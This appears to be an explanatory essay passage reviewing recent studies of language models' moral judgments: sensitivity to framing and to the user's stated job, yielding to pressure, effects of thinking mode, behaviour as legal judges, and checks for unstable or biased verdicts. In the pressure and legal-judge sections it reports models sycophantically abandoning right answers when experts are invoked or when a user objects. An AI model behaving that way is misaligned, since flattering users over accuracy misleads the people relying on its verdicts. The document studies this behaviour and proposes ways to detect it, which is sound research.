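A reliable judge should change a verdict when a morally relevant fact changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule, and on variants that spelled out the benefit of breaking it, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the agent's family. In most of the shifts they measured, the models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

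In a survey of 132 participants on 20 of the dilemmas, people shifted in the same direction as the models. But family ties moved people most (12.2 points) and an explicit benefit least (8.3), whereas most models responded most to the benefit. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as people did. GPT-4o-mini gave the same category of answer as people in 65 per cent of the original dilemmas, and the correlations between its shifts and theirs ranged from 0.28 to 0.50. OpenHermes-2.5, a small open model, agreed with people in only 35 per cent, but two of its three correlations were above 0.5.

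With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance, so we can't use these figures to rank the models. They still give a reason to doubt that agreement on a standard story carries over to a changed one. Sauter and Schirmer measured what a model would do, and changing the story might affect its judgement of someone else who did the same thing differently.

A user's profession can shift a model's rating of how wrong an act is, though it should matter less than the facts. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, ran 12,000 conversations with two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The user talked about work in one of 20 jobs, without expressing any moral opinion, then asked the model to rate how wrong an act was from 0 to 100. The ten acts included killing,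 cheating and breaking the law.

GPT-4.1-mini's average rating for breaking the law differed by 36 points between the job rated most leniently and the job rated most harshly, and Gemini's differed by 22. Debt collectors, repossession agents and casino pit bosses tended to get harsher ratings for breaking the law, and community organisers more lenient ones. Gemini's ratings of killing hardly moved from the top of the scale.

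The models rated acts described in bare phrases, with no person, belief or motive attached. A model might imagine fraud when a debt collector asks about breaking the law and a sit-in when a community organiser does, and those offences can deserve different ratings. A full story leaves less room for the model to imagine different acts. Fourie and colleagues also lacked a baseline conversation in which the user had no implied profession, because in their trials the models guessed one even from generic talk. They can show that the ratings depend on the user, but not which user gets an undistorted rating.

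### Yielding to pressure

Users argue with verdicts they dislike. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models, up to GPT-4o, questions with two possible answers. They then added a claim that experts, or most people, favoured one answer, without arguing for it. The table shows how often the models changed their answers after the most forceful claims.

| | Wrong answers corrected when the claim was right (%) | Right answers abandoned when the claim was wrong (%) |
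|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 40.2 | 31.8 |
| Moral questions | 36.8 | 37.1 |

Kim and Flanigan divide the first rate by the second for each model. The average ratio is 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. They conclude that models can tell good pressure from bad on factual but not moral questions.

Their figures suggest another reading. Before any pressure, the models matched the answer key on 50.3 per cent of the moral questions, about what guessing would achieve. If chance determined which of a model's answers counted as right, the model would be no more likely to keep the right ones under pressure, and the two rates would be about equal however it handled pressure. GPT-3.5 could already rank everyday acts much as people do, so the low scores may come from the questions or their format rather than from moral ignorance.

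One remaining problem is that models sometimes give up a moral answer because someone mentions experts. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68 per cent of the moral answers that matched the answer key, GPT-4o 13 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B 10 per cent. Asking the models to reason first made them give in more often to both right and wrong claims, and telling them to ignore other people's opinions made them give in less often to both. The role a model takes may also matter. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models were harder to persuade when they judged an argument as outside observers than when they answered in the first person.

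### Whether thinking first changes the verdict

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared instant answers with those given in thinking mode, in which a model reasons at greater length before it answers. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode and labelled its answer with an ethical framework, such as utilitarian (judging by consequences) or deontological (judging by duties and rules). The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the majority answer changed between modes.

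| | Verdict changed | Framework label changed | Average tokens spent thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 9 | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 10 | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 11 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | 19 | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9 | 15 | 2,639 |

Thinking seldom changed a verdict, but it changed the label on the explanation more often. Many of these changes may be ordinary variation, because the labels also varied between the three runs within one mode, in 4 to 22 of the scenarios depending on the model and mode. Labels are also poor summaries of explanations, so the changes don't establish that the models reached the same verdict for new reasons.

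The models disagreed about 21 of the scenarios in instant mode. When the models thought before answering, the average number of pairs that agreed on these scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Some increase was likely anyway, because Madur selected these scenarios for their disagreement. Madur calls the result directional and notes that it is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

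Claude's 33 tokens are about two sentences, so this tested thinking only lightly, but other studies had similar results. Sauter and Schirmer found only marginal differences when they switched reasoning on. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their 1,200-item sample to four reasoning models, 19.4 per cent of verdicts still changed. The written reasoning did help to identify doubtful cases. When the models re-checked their conclusion under all three forms of the question, their verdicts agreed 38 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when they never re-checked it. The re-checking probably didn't cause the disagreement, since different models tended to re-check the same disputes.

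Reasoning helped much more with the case of Mary's mouldy crisps than with Madur's scenarios, once a hint made the models consider what Mary knew. Extra thinking is most likely to change a verdict when it brings in a fact that the first answer left out, and Madur's scenarios were not designed to hide anyone's beliefs.

### Models as legal judges

Courts hear both parties, which ought to help with one-sided accounts. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that a judge must be open to persuasion without simply following the better advocate. To see where models fall between these extremes, they took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the human judges. Four models wrote arguments for each side. Twenty model judges, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, then read the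 facts and one argument per side and chose a winner.

The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so an advocate would win half of its cases before a judge that paid no attention to the arguments. They measured persuadability for each pair of advocates as

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of wins and *n* is the number of cases. This is the distance between the better advocate's win rate and one half. Averaged over all pairs, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, which means that the better advocate won 58 to 70 per cent of the time. With about 100 cases per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would still score about 0.04, because one advocate would usually be a little luckier. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of cases.

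Suttle and Lillis also reversed the order of the two sides. In a further test, they gave a judge only the argument against the conclusion it had reached from the facts alone. They did this once in a new session and once as a reply to the judge's own answer. The table gives percentages for four of the set-ups.

| Judge | Better advocate's average win rate | Winner changed when the order changed | Changed sides: argument in a new session | Changed sides: argument as a reply |
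|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.3 | 18.1 | 11 | 55 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.8 | 17.2 | 17 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 68.5 | 24.1 | 74 | 46 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58.9 | 57.8 | 82 | 77 |

The side GPT-5-nano picked depended on the order of the arguments in more than half of the cases, and almost any one-sided argument changed its verdict. It apparently could not tell the better argument from the worse, although it looks like the most independent judge in the first column. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its position when the opposing argument was presented afresh, but usually gave it up when a user made the same argument in reply. Suttle and Lillis see this as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and think that presenting two opposed parties largely removes it because there is no single user to agree with.

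Some winners would have changed even if the order of the arguments had not been reversed, because the judges' answers vary between runs. With no arguments to read, Claude gave its usual answer in 97 per cent of runs and GPT-5-nano in 72 per cent. A fairer comparison would show each judge the same arguments twice in the same order.

The better advocates may have won by making better legal points, so their winning is not in itself a fault. There is some evidence that content mattered. An advocate that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case beat the same advocate without it in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin.

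The appeals had no agreed right answer. Suttle and Lillis chose them because the judges disagreed, whether or not the case depended on anyone's state of mind. Their results therefore concern how models handle competing arguments, and don't measure how well a model would decide whether a defendant knew that a drink contained poison.

### Why good moral prose inspires trust

People often rate models' writing about right and wrong highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was the best answer from 68 philosophy undergraduates. Participants, who did not know that a computer was involved, rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous,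 and agreed with them more. They saw no reliable difference in compassion. The preference was moderate, and GPT-4 led on agreement by about two pairs in ten.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people judged advice on 50 dilemmas and rated GPT-4o's as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. The two did not differ in perceived nuance.

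Neither result is evidence that the model correctly inferred what anyone believed or intended. None of the ten questions that Aharoni and colleagues asked was about the wrongdoer's beliefs, and at least one story stated the motive, so the model didn't have to infer it. In that story, a man robs a passer-by "hoping to get money for drugs". In a real dispute, the model would have to infer beliefs and motives, but a rater who has read only the same account can't check whether the inference is right. Someone who had heard only from Grace's friend would be impressed by an eloquent paragraph about betrayal, even if the label said "sugar" and the paragraph was wrong.

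Style may explain part of the appeal, as a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues argues in its title, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. When Aharoni and colleagues later told their participants that a computer had written half of the passages, 80 per cent identified the computer's passage in more than half of the pairs, and most mentioned word choice or length.

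People can also admire a passage without relying on it. The same participants rated their willingness to ask a chatbot for moral advice at 2.4 on average, on a scale where 1 meant "not at all" and 3 meant "somewhat".

### Three faults and how to detect them

A verdict is unreliable if the model blames Grace today and excuses her tomorrow, or changes its answer when the friend rephrases the complaint. Repeating the question in separate sessions, in different words, will usually reveal this instability, but three runs are too few. A model that blames Grace in 70 per cent of runs will give the same verdict in all three runs 37 per cent of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), but in all of ten runs only about 3 per cent of the time. Repeating an identical prompt can also miss the problem. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times running on 96 per cent of the Reddit disputes, yet 39 per cent of its verdicts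 changed when van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions to another message.

A verdict can also be stable but biased. A model that always sides with the narrator will blame Grace however her friend words the complaint. The models that Wu and Shi tested all judged a whistleblower's motives more favourably than people did, and repeating the question would not have revealed this bias. To find a bias, we have to change something that should not affect the verdict, such as who tells the story, what job the user has or which side comes first. If the bias does not depend on any such feature, we need to check the model's verdicts against cases in which the truth later came out.

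A model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, for instance by excusing Grace because the word "sugar" appears in the story. Repeating the question won't reveal this, and neither will reversing the narrator if both versions contain the word. An evaluator can test for it by changing only what Grace believed to see whether the verdict changes, then changing the words but not the belief to see whether it stays the same. Asking the model to explain its verdict is a weaker test, since the stated reason may not be the real one.

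| Check | Fault it can reveal | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again in new sessions and other words | Unstable verdict | Tested on Reddit disputes. Disputes with varied answers at first were also the ones most affected by rewriting |
| Let the other party tell the story | Bias towards the narrator | Cheng and colleagues used opposing framings to find the bias. This does not show that the check improves verdicts |
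| Reverse the order of the two sides | Bias towards one position, or instability | Tested on 20 legal judge set-ups |
| Change the user's stated job | Bias from the user's identity | Tested in two small models, on bare phrases |
| Ask first what the person knew | Verdict that ignores a recognised belief | Gu and colleagues tested it on short stories, where it helped some models greatly |
| Change only the person's belief or purpose | Right verdict for the wrong reason | Tested on invented stories, seldom with a question about blame |

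The friend who drank the coffee could use several of these checks. She could first ask the model what Grace knew when she picked up the spoon, and which words in the account show it. A careful answer would be that the account does not settle this. She could then ask which missing fact would change the verdict most, and the answer should mention the label. Kilov and colleagues graded models on identifying useful further information, but nobody appears to have tested whether asking models to do this improves their verdicts on blame.

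If Grace's version is available, the model should read both versions together in a new session, rather than receive hers as an objection to a verdict it has already given. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 support this advice, though other models were no more easily swayed when the other side came in a reply than when it came in a new session. Even in the large closed models that Suttle and Lillis tested, reversing the order of the sides changed 11 to 18 per cent of the results. Both orders are worth running, and if the verdicts differ, the question of blame is best treated as undecided.
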